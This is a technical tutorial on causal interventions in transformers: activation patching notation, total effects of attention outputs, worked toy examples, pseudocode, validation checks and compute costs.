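# Causal interventions and total effects on nodes in transformer computation graphs

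## A transformer as a causal model

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, and predicts how it continues. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network computes many intermediate results between input and prediction, and anyone with its weights can read any of them, or change one and let the rest of the computation run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use this to work out which intermediate results an output depends on. Their definitions come from causal inference, a branch of statistics used mainly in medicine, economics and the social sciences. The central quantity is the total effect of a node, which is the change in the output when one intermediate result takes a different value and everything after it responds.

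### The forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token of the input text, called the prompt, has a numbered position. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, as a candidate for the next token, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For example, a model that correctly completes the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" gives "baseball" the highest logit. This prompt comes from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used to study a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

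A forward pass computes logits from tokens. An embedding table first maps each token to a vector, which is the initial state of the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of layers then adds to the stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs so far.

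In symbols, let $z_t^l$ be the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $z_t^0$ the embedding, and let $a_t^l$ and $m_t^l$ be the outputs of attention and MLP. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$a_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{\le t}^{l-1})\big)$$

$$\hat z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l$$

$$m_t^l = \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat z_t^l)\big)$$

$$z_t^l = \hat z_t^l + m_t^l$$

$$\pi_t = \mathrm{Norm}(z_t^L)\,W_U$$

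The subscript $\le t$ means that attention at position $t$ takes the streams at positions 1 to $t$ as input. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned gains. The last line is the unembedding, whose matrix $W_U$ has one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised final stream with a token's column is that token's logit in $\pi_t$.

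An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the available positions, forms a weighted sum of vectors projected from their streams, and projects the sum back to the width of the stream. The heads' results add up to $a_t^l$. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers, 64 query heads per layer, a stream of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Its MLPs are mixtures of experts, in which a router selects 4 of 128 small networks for each token.

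In most models, the MLP runs after attention, as in the equations above. Apart from the numbering of layers, these equations follow *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). Some models run the two in parallel, which changes the computation graph because the MLP takes $z_t^{l-1}$ as its input and never receives the attention output of its own layer. They do this for speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on an early open model, cites a 15% gain in throughput observed with an earlier codebase. Cohere also used the parallel form in *Command A* (2025) and kept it in its 2026 models, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. McGrath and colleagues print the parallel form for the MLP, although in the model they studied the MLP follows attention.

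### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a recipe for computing them. McGrath and colleagues define it by four ingredients:

- exogenous variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables $V$, whose values the model computes;
- a deterministic function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from some of the other variables, its parents;
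- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

We can turn the recipe into a causal graph by drawing an arrow from each parent to its child. The values of the outside variables determine the values of all the others.

A transformer fits this definition without adjustment. The prompt is the external variable. The internal variables are the streams, attention outputs, MLP outputs and logits, and the functions are the equations of the forward pass. Statisticians usually also give each variable a noise term to represent unmeasured influences, as in the textbook definition repeated in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), but a transformer has no such influences. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation, so chance enters only when the experimenter draws prompts or interventions at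 random. The router in a mixture of experts is also an ordinary function of the stream. Sampling the next token is random, but it happens after the logits are computed and lies outside the graph.

The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network into variables. McGrath and colleagues use whole layer outputs at a position. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses single heads, so the 80-layer Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs at every position. The graph is dense under any division because the residual stream is a running sum. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 32 layers, each with an attention output and an MLP output, which makes 64 outputs per position. If the streams are not included as variables, each output is a parent of every later one, and there are $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ arrows at a single position. A parallel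 design of the same depth would have 32 fewer, because no layer would have an arrow from its attention output to its MLP output.

A model small enough to work through by hand has one outside variable and three internal ones:

$$A = 4u, \qquad B = \max(0,\ 3u - A), \qquad Y = A + B$$

Here $u$ is the prompt. It equals 1 for a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour under study, and 0 for a corrupted prompt, which serves as contrast. For example, the clean prompt could be a sentence about Honus Wagner, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence about a footballer. $A$ is an early attention output and $B$ is a later one, both at the final position and both reduced from vectors to single numbers. $Y$ is the outcome, which could be the logit of "baseball". For simplicity, it equals $A + B$, without normalisation. $B$ has two parents, $u$ and $A$, and is zero whenever $A$ is at least $3u$.

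| Run | $u$ | $A$ | $3u - A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across these two runs, $A$ and $Y$ change together while $B$ stays constant. This does not establish that $B$ plays no part in the computation, because its equation contains $A$ and neither run shows what happens when $A$ takes a value that does not match the prompt.

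### The do-operator

An intervention produces that kind of mismatch. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $do(Z = z')$ replaces the function for $Z$ with a constant function that returns $z'$ whatever values the parents of $Z$ hold. This removes the arrows into $Z$ from the graph but leaves the arrows out of it and all other functions unchanged. In the small model, $do(A = 0)$ replaces $A = 4u$ with $A = 0$. The prompt then has no influence on $A$, though it still influences $B$ through the term $3u$. In a real network, the experimenter does this with a few lines of code that swap one array for another in the middle of the forward pass.

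Asiaee calls this a hard intervention and contrasts it with a soft one, which swaps in a different function (for example, a linear approximation to a group of units) instead of a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also counts the choice of a prompt as an intervention on the input variables.

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on which variable the experimenter overwrites. *Beyond Importance* (2026) notes that overwriting a layer output such as $a_t^l$ changes only that component's contribution, because the update is additive and the rest of the stream carries through. Overwriting the stream $z_t^l$ itself discards the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. The only information from that position that survives is what attention at other positions had already picked up.

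Reading every value in a transformer is not enough to tell which ones cause a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with a chatbot that refuses some requests. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately. They may cause the refusal, or earlier layers may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Replacing the activations while leaving the remaining computation intact can distinguish these cases. Reading them cannot, because the prompt is a common cause of everything in the network.

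### What lies downstream of a node

An intervention can change only the nodes downstream of it, and in a language model the causal mask largely determines which nodes those are. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions. The mask sets the scores for attending to later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those scores into weights of exactly zero. Attention is the only operation in the standard block that moves information between positions, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out in its introduction to the architecture; normalisation and MLPs work on one position at a time.

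Suppose an experimenter overwrites the attention output of layer $l$ at position $s$. At that position, this can change the MLP output of the same layer (if the MLP runs after attention), the outputs of all later layers, and the logits. At later positions, nothing in layer $l$ changes, but from layer $l+1$ onwards attention can read the altered residual stream at $s$ and spread the change. Positions before $s$ are unaffected.

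Overwriting an attention output in the last layer at any position before the final one cannot change the final position's logits, because no later attention layer can carry the change there. This is a useful test for experimental code, which has a bug if those logits change.

In gpt-oss, every other attention layer uses windowed attention, limited to a band of 128 tokens. A change at one position can therefore affect a position outside that band only through an unrestricted layer or through several windowed layers in succession.

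A path in the graph means that a node can respond to an intervention, but how strongly it responds has to be measured. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped each layer only at positions up to a chosen point, then measured how much later layers' contributions changed at the positions after it. Except for a few layers at the very top, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect at those later positions, even though the second-half layers mattered for the prediction at the current position. The sample is small and limited to arithmetic, but the result suggests that many of the paths between positions in the upper half of that model transmit very little of an intervention's effect.

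Several recent designs depart from the textbook equations, so their graphs must differ too. As of November 2026, many models in Raschka's catalogue replace most attention layers with other operations that also carry information forward between positions. The Marin project's base model applies convolutions that each cover four tokens to its attention outputs. If the node is the attention output before the convolution, a change at $s$ reaches the next three positions within the same layer, and the last-layer test above no longer holds. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so a layer number alone does not identify a node in those layers.

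*Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, in which the input to a layer is a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layer outputs instead of their sum. The weight on each output depends on the output itself, and the weights sum to one, so overwriting one output rescales the contributions of all the others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, uses a version of this scheme. The definitions of causal model and intervention apply to all of these networks, but the list of each node's parents has to come from the architecture under study.

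### How this differs from medicine and economics

A doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Patients who take the drug may differ from those who do not, many relevant variables go unmeasured, and the causal graph is itself a hypothesis. Much of causal inference theory is about when one can still recover an effect from the available data.

McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties with neural networks are almost the opposite. The experimenter knows the causal model down to the individual parameter, can read all variables at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. The experimenter can also run the same prompt with and without the intervention while keeping everything else the same, so the effect on that prompt is the difference between the two results. Joshi and colleagues warn that most counterfactual claims about language models are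 unverifiable without controlled supervision, but they mean claims about interventions nobody has observed. Their warning doesn't apply to a prompt on which someone has run the intervention, but it does apply when the claim extends to other prompts.

Treating a transformer as a causal model does not assume that the network has learned to reason about causes. McGrath and colleagues explicitly disclaim that assumption, which is unnecessary because a transformer with random weights has the same causal graph as a trained one.

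In medicine, people understood variables such as dose, age and blood pressure before anyone drew a causal graph, but an attention output in gpt-oss is a list of 2,880 numbers with no label. Geiger and colleagues write that in one obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, but these facts are opaque to us. It is also not settled which groups of numbers make the right variables. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse. The small model above avoids the problem because its $A$ and $B$ are single numbers with known equations. In a real network, an experimenter can measure a node's effect precisely and still not know what the node represents.

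## Naming nodes, their values and interventions

Interpretability papers use the word "activation" both for a place in the computation graph and for the numbers it holds on a given prompt. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with a convention from statistics, in which a capital letter names a node and a lower-case letter with an input names its value. $A_t^l$ is the attention output of layer $l$ at position $t$ on any prompt, and $a_t^l(x)$ is the vector it holds when the model runs on prompt $x$. In the small model, the node $A$ has values $a(1) = 4$ on the clean prompt and $a(0) = 0$ on the corrupted one.

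### Reading an intervention

The outcome after an intervention has this form:

$$Y\big(x \mid do(A_t^l = a_t^l(x'))\big)$$

Read aloud, it is "the outcome on prompt $x$ when we overwrite the attention output of layer $l$ at position $t$ with the value it takes on prompt $x'$". It has four parts:

- $Y$ is the number read from the model's output, such as the logit of "baseball".
- $x$, before the bar, is the context, meaning the prompt on which the model runs during the intervention.
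- $A_t^l$ is the node that the experimenter overwrites.
- $a_t^l(x')$ is the replacement. To get it, the experimenter first runs the model on $x'$ and saves the vector.

Researchers call this operation activation patching. McGrath and colleagues often write the replacement activation as $\tilde a_t^l$, a convenient shorthand that omits the prompt the activation came from.

In the small model, $Y(1 \mid do(A = a(0)))$ is the outcome on the clean prompt with $A$ set to its value on the corrupted prompt. Setting $A = 0$ gives $B = \max(0, 3 - 0) = 3$, so $Y = 3$. This differs from both unpatched outcomes, 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, because the patched run mixes the two prompts.

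The example also shows that "the value of $B$ on the clean prompt" is ambiguous after an upstream intervention. The value is $b(1) = 0$ without the intervention and $b(1 \mid do(A = 0)) = 3$ with it. Experimenters should therefore record the prompt and any active interventions with each saved value.

### Notation in other papers

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use $n$ for a node and $n(x)$ for its value on $x$. They write the intervention with an arrow, like an assignment in a computer program, and call the corrupted prompt $x^{\text{noise}}$.

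Geiger and colleagues use capitals for variables and lower case for values, with bold type for sets of either. A partial setting assigns values to some of the variables, and a total setting assigns values to all of them. A hard intervention is a partial setting. The notation has no separate place for the prompt, because choosing a prompt also counts as an intervention. They also stipulate that no two variables share a value, so a zero at $A$ and a zero at $B$ count as different values. A list of values alone therefore identifies the nodes it overwrites.

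Other papers use looser notation. Joshi and colleagues write a lower-case letter on both sides of the equals sign. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, leave out the $do$. In their notation, $e$ is an edge, a connection from one node to another.

| Source | Node or edge | Value on $x'$ | Outcome or model after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | $A_t^l$ | $a_t^l(x')$ | $\pi_t(x \mid do(A_t^l = a_t^l(x')))$ |
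| Kramár and colleagues | $n$ | $n(x')$ | $\mathcal{M}(x \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x')))$ |
| Geiger and colleagues | $X$ | $x$, a setting of $X$ | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{i}}$, the model under setting $\mathbf{i}$ |
| Joshi and colleagues | $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ | $\mathbf{a}'^{(l)}$ | $p(\mathbf{y} \mid do(\mathbf{a}^{(l)} = \mathbf{a}'^{(l)}))$ |
| Haklay and colleagues | $e$ | $e_{x'}$ | $M(x \mid e = e_{x'})$ |

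The letter $x$ denotes the prompt in most of these papers, but in causal abstraction it denotes the value of whichever variable $X$ is under discussion.

### From one value to a claim about the node

Using one word for both a node and its value makes it easy to mistake a finding about a single prompt for a description of what the node does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 Small in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They use the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". They varied the order in which the two names first appear and traced which signals make each attention head attend where it does.

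Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer to the end of the sentence, took part whether the recipient's name came first or second, but the signals reaching it differed so much between the two orders that their cosine similarity was negative. When the name comes second, earlier heads mark it with a signal that another language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An experimenter who tested only one order would mistake a rule that the head follows on half of the prompts for a general one. The verbal descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, but the difference in the signals does not depend on them.

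The problem extends to circuits, which are sets of nodes and edges that together account for a behaviour. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead found a circuit on 600 prompts of one variant of a task and tested it on other variants. The circuit carried over in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

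Averaging over many prompts does not solve this, because an average can hide a node that matters on only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues define a node's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. If overwriting a node lowers the outcome by 3 on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is −0.03, and it ranks below a node with an effect of −0.1 on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such nodes, which responded only to a particular name.

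Effects with opposite signs also cancel in the average, so a node that adds 2 on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half averages zero. Taking absolute values before averaging fixes this, but the rare node still scores only 0.03. Plotting individual prompts along with the average, as McGrath and colleagues do, reveals both nodes' effects.

### Matching positions between prompts

The position in $A_t^l$ is a number, but the experimenter usually cares about a role, such as the subject of the sentence. If the subject is "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another, every later token is at least one place later in the second prompt. Copying the value at position 6 of one prompt into position 6 of the other then puts information about one word where information about another belongs. The code runs without an error and the outcome may well change, but the experimenter can learn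 little about the node's role from that change.

One remedy is to write prompts whose tokens line up. Kramár and colleagues paired a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China, and made sure each place name was a single token. Haklay and colleagues call a dataset fully aligned when every position has the same meaning in all its prompts, and partially aligned when a few roles can be located in every prompt but the rest differ. For prompts of varying length, they divide each prompt into labelled spans and add up the token scores within each span, so that "war" and "Black Plague" each count as one subject.

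The notation can handle unequal lengths, because the position of the node and the position of the value need not be the same. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Google's Gemma 2-2B examples of a three-token pattern and asked for the last token of a new one. A prompt with one example has 11 tokens, and a prompt with ten has 65. Both end at the point where the model must answer. With $H$ for the output of a head, the intervention at that point is

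$$do\big(H_{11} = h_{65}(x')\big)$$

Patching the relevant heads from the ten-example prompt, each at the position that matched its role, raised accuracy on one pattern from 17% to 88%. Some heads could not be patched into a prompt with no examples, because they write at the last token of an example.

Before the first token on which two aligned prompts differ, every node has the same value in both, because attention cannot read later tokens, so patching there changes nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports estimated effects of zero in all 75 runs at the 17 positions where the clean and corrupted prompts coincide. A zero at such a position results from the choice of prompts and is not evidence about the node.

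When a method ignores position and gives each edge a single score, effects of opposite sign at different positions can cancel, as they can in averages over prompts. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small twice, once with this cancellation and once without it. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by one method on different subsets of the data. Summing also favours an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

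### Why the bar is not conditioning

In probability, a vertical bar means "given that", so $P(y \mid z)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $Z$ happens to equal $z$. The bar in $Y(x \mid do(\ldots))$ separates the context from the experimenter's change to the model and does not select cases.

The small model shows how far apart the readings can be. Suppose that half of the prompts are clean and half corrupted:

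$$E[Y \mid A = 0] = 0$$

$$E[Y \mid do(A = 0)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 0) = 1.5$$

$$Y(1 \mid do(A = 0)) = 3$$

The first line is the average outcome over only the prompts on which $A$ is naturally zero, which are the corrupted ones. The second is the average outcome over all prompts when the experimenter sets $A$ to zero on each. The third is the outcome for one clean prompt and involves no probability.

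In a real network, conditioning on a node's exact value is almost useless, because a vector of thousands of numbers will rarely recur on a prompt with different text. The condition $A = a(x')$ therefore selects little more than $x'$ itself, so anyone who reads the bar as conditioning will expect the patched run to reproduce the corrupted prompt's output.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply these rungs to their example of a chatbot that refuses requests, writing $\mathbf{h}$ for an internal representation and $\mathbf{y}$ for whether the model refuses.

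| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association, $p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h})$ | Does $\mathbf{h}$ predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
| Intervention, $p(\mathbf{y} \mid do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}}))$ | Does overwriting $\mathbf{h}$ change the rate of refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual, $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}(\mathbf{x}_0)$ | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if $\mathbf{h}$ had been different? | The change would have caused refusal in this forward pass |

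A successful intervention does not show that the layer is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same intervention will work on new kinds of prompt. A correct counterfactual applies only to the run in which the intervention was made.

Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching as an intervention, the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, rather than a counterfactual, the third. Computing a counterfactual in Pearl's account takes three steps: infer the outside conditions behind the observed run, make the change, and recompute with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step. This seems too strict for a named node, because the prompt is the only outside condition, and rerunning the model on the same prompt with the node overwritten completes all three steps. They list when patching and counterfactuals coincide as an open question.

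Their placement is right for results averaged over prompts and for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had not represented honesty. No array in the forward pass is labelled "honesty", so the experimenter needs further assumptions to know which change would answer the question.

The same researchers compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method supported, for example when a paper used "encodes" for something a classifier could only decode. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. Language models classified the claims, and their labels agreed only moderately. "May encode" was also scored the same as "encodes", so the result measures how a hasty reader could interpret a sentence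 and does not imply that the experiments were wrong.

### Choosing what counts as a node

An intervention treats everything inside a node as one unit. The experimenter therefore decides in advance which differences the experiment can detect.

| Node | What it merges | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention layer | All heads in the layer | Attention from the MLP |
| Output of one head | Where the head attends and what it copies | One head from another |
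| Query, key or value | Everything encoded in that vector | Choosing a position from copying its content |
| MLP neuron | Unrelated concepts that activate the same neuron | Parts of a concept spread over many neurons |
| Learned feature | Whatever its training objective grouped together | Overlapping patterns in the same neurons |
| Residual stream at a position | The embedding and all earlier outputs there | One position from another |

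A head's output can refer to either of two vectors. In Gemma 2-2B, the head computes a weighted sum, which is a vector of 256 numbers, and the output projection turns it into a vector of 2,304 numbers for the residual stream. The projection is a fixed matrix, so patching in a value from another prompt gives the same result before or after the projection. The choice matters when the experimenter writes in an invented vector, because the head could never produce most vectors of 2,304 numbers.

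Queries, keys and values split the head further. For a head at position $t$,

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts} v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Overwriting the query $q_t$ changes the attention weights at position $t$ only. Overwriting the key $k_s$ changes one score at position $s$ and at every later position, and the softmax then shifts the other weights too. Overwriting the value vector $v_s$ leaves the head's weights alone and changes what it copies. (This "value" is a part of the attention mechanism, unrelated to the value of a node.) Kramár and colleagues patch all three and the head's output as well, because a query shows no effect when it is the same on both prompts.

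Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so overwriting one key changes the input of four query heads. Software can hide this sharing. TransformerLens, the library Wessel used, gives each query head its own copy of the shared weights, and therefore its own copy of each key. Overwriting one copy leaves the other three heads using the old key, which cannot happen in the original network. To intervene on the shared key, the experimenter has to overwrite all four copies. Patches to head outputs, like Wessel's, avoid this problem.

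Finer nodes are far more numerous. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, compared with 163,840 attention and MLP layer outputs. Neurons also may not be the right unit, since one neuron can respond to unrelated things and one concept can involve many neurons. Learned features are meant to address this. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that re-expresses a vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These features are not part of the forward pass until someone adds them. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of the word "feature", which can mean a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element or a component of a circuit. Learned subspaces can also serve as nodes, after a change of coordinates.

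An intervention on a very coarse node can be trivial. Joshi and colleagues ask what a model would output for "The Eiffel Tower is in" if layer 5 held its value from "The Colosseum is in". If layer 5's value means the residual stream at every position, and the prompts have the same number of tokens, the model outputs whatever it would for the Colosseum prompt, because the later layers receive nothing from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

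The choice of node also affects whether two computations look the same, so a claim that two circuits are the same is incomplete without the size of their nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of single neurons were more specific but less consistent. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model reuses heads across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, while many of the signals passing between those heads differ by language.

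### Interventions on several nodes

An experimenter can overwrite any number of nodes in one run. Kramár and colleagues write $do(\eta \leftarrow \eta(x'))$ for a set of nodes $\eta$, where each node receives its own value from $x'$. A node in the set keeps its assigned value even if it lies downstream of another node in the set.

In the small model, the clean outcome is 4. Setting $A$ to its corrupted value gives 3. Setting $B$ to its corrupted value leaves the outcome at 4, since $B$ is zero on both prompts. Setting both gives

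$$Y\big(1 \mid do(A = a(0),\ B = b(0))\big) = 0 + 0 = 0$$

The two changes lower the outcome by 1 and 0 when made separately, but by 4 when made together. Several fast methods that Kramár and colleagues test assume that a set's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, which is far from true here.

A set of nodes is often the natural unit for an intervention. Wessel patched 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads into a prompt without any examples and raised accuracy on one pattern from 1% to 56%, whereas patching only the nine heads that retrieve the answer raised it to just 18%. The set can also be everything outside a proposed circuit. *A Implies B* (2024), which examines logical reasoning in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 models, runs an altered prompt with all heads outside the circuit frozen at their values from the original prompt. It does not freeze the MLPs, so the result depends on them as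 well as on the heads in the circuit. An intervention on an edge is narrower than freezing whole nodes, because it changes only what one node passes to another.

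## Computing the total effect of an attention output

The total effect of a node compares two settings of that node on the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues define it for any node $Z$, outcome $Y$ and context $u$:

$$TE(z \to z', Y, u) = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z))$$

In both terms, every node downstream of $Z$ recomputes from the value that $Z$ now holds. Swapping $z$ and $z'$ reverses the sign.

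The small model shows why the definition has to name both values. On the clean prompt, setting $A$ to a number $a$ makes $B$ equal to $\max(0, 3 - a)$, so

$$Y(1 \mid do(A = a)) = a + \max(0, 3 - a) = \max(a, 3)$$

Changing $A$ from 4 to 0 lowers the outcome from 4 to 3, but changing it from 2 to 0 leaves the outcome at 3. The total effect of $A$ therefore depends on both its starting value and its ending value.

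### From the definition to a subtraction

In most experiments the starting value is the one the node takes anyway. For an attention output $A_t^l$ on prompt $x$, with a replacement $\tilde a_t^l$ saved from another prompt, the definition reads

$$TE(a_t^l(x) \to \tilde a_t^l,\ Y,\ x) = Y(x \mid do(A_t^l = \tilde a_t^l)) - Y(x \mid do(A_t^l = a_t^l(x)))$$

The last term simplifies. The intervention $do(A_t^l = a_t^l(x))$ replaces the node's function with a constant, but on prompt $x$ the function would have returned exactly that constant. The next node downstream therefore receives the same inputs as in an ordinary run and computes the same value. So does the node after it, and so on up to the outcome. This leaves

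$$TE = Y(x \mid do(A_t^l = \tilde a_t^l)) - Y(x)$$

which is the patched outcome minus the ordinary outcome. The step depends on the context, because the same constant would be a real change on any other prompt. It also depends on the forward pass being deterministic.

In the small model, $do(A = 4)$ on the clean prompt gives $B = \max(0, 3 - 4) = 0$ and $Y = 4$, the same values as in the clean run. Setting $A = 0$ gives $B = 3$ and $Y = 3$, so the total effect is $3 - 4 = -1$. In the clean run $Y$ comes entirely from $A$, but setting $A$ to 0 lowers $Y$ by only 1 because $B$ rises from 0 to 3.

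### The procedure

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, describe a patched run as an ordinary run with exceptions. The program computes the nodes in graph order, and whenever it reaches a location on the patch list it uses the supplied vector instead of the computed one. With a function `run` that works this way, the total effects of all attention outputs on one clean prompt take a few lines:

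```
y_clean = outcome(run(clean))
effect  = zeros(layers, positions)

for alt in alternatives:
    saved = attention_outputs(run(alt))
    for l in layers:
        for t in positions:
            logits = run(clean, overwrite = {(l, t): saved[l, t]})
            effect[l, t] += outcome(logits) - y_clean

effect = effect / len(alternatives)
```

The last line averages the effects of several replacements. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 alternative prompts for each clean prompt, because the effect varied a great deal from one replacement to the next. (Zeros or an average activation can also serve as the replacement.)

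The function `outcome` must use the logit of the same token in every run. McGrath and colleagues track the token that the unpatched model ranks highest, such as "baseball". If the code looked up the top-ranked token again after each patch, it would compare the logit of "baseball" with the logit of whatever token replaced it, which would hide the change in the logit of "baseball" itself.

### Checking the code

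Bugs in patching code rarely raise an error, so the code needs tests with known answers. One such test, which follows from the derivation above, is that overwriting a node with its own value must leave the logits unchanged. This test is not enough on its own because it also passes when the overwriting code never runs.

Overwriting the input embeddings at every position with those of the corrupted prompt removes all information about the clean prompt, so the logits must match those of the corrupted run. This check requires prompts of equal length. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score text, copies saved activations only at positions that both prompts have, so with prompts of different lengths the logits would not match even if the code were correct.

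*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) documents a bug of this kind in a study of why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, often uses a word that the prompt forbids. The first version of the patching code reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified, so each result depended on the patches before it. The corrected version starts every patched run afresh and checks that running the patching code with no patches reproduces the ordinary probability exactly. This check catches the bug only if it runs after some real patches, because the cached state is unmodified until then.

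Rounding also produces differences unrelated to the node. Rana ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and evaluated 250 prompts in different batches. The probability of the next token differed between batches by a median of 0.003, a 90th percentile of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.18. On a single prompt, an effect of a few hundredths could therefore be rounding noise if the patched and ordinary outcomes come from different batches. Computing both in the same batch layout, or in 32-bit precision, reduces the problem.

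### What it costs

For a model with 32 layers, a prompt of 20 tokens and 15 alternative prompts, the loop makes

$$32 \times 20 \times 15 = 9{,}600$$

patched runs per clean prompt, plus 15 runs to save the replacements and one ordinary run. Over the 1,209 Counterfact prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, this would come to 11.6 million patched runs. They patched only the final position, which takes 480 runs per prompt for the attention layers and as many again for the MLPs.

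An experimenter can reduce the computation without any approximation. Patching layer $l$ changes nothing before it, so a patched run can start at that layer from the saved clean streams. With 32 layers, each run then computes 16.5 layers on average instead of 32. An experimenter who doesn't need to distinguish positions can also overwrite a component at all positions in one run, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) does for the heads of GPT-2 Small. That would cut the 9,600 runs to 480, but each node would then be a component at all positions instead of at one.

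### Position

The outcome usually comes from the logits at the final position. An attention output at an earlier position reaches them only through later attention layers, so in the last layer its total effect on them is exactly zero. This makes $19 \times 15 = 285$ of the 9,600 runs in the example above unnecessary. The same node can still strongly affect the model's prediction at its own position.

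Effects at the final position can also be small because later layers can read the same information from earlier positions. Rana took prompts with the instruction not to use a word, and overwrote the residual stream at the final position with its value from the same prompt without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, because the instruction was still present at earlier positions.

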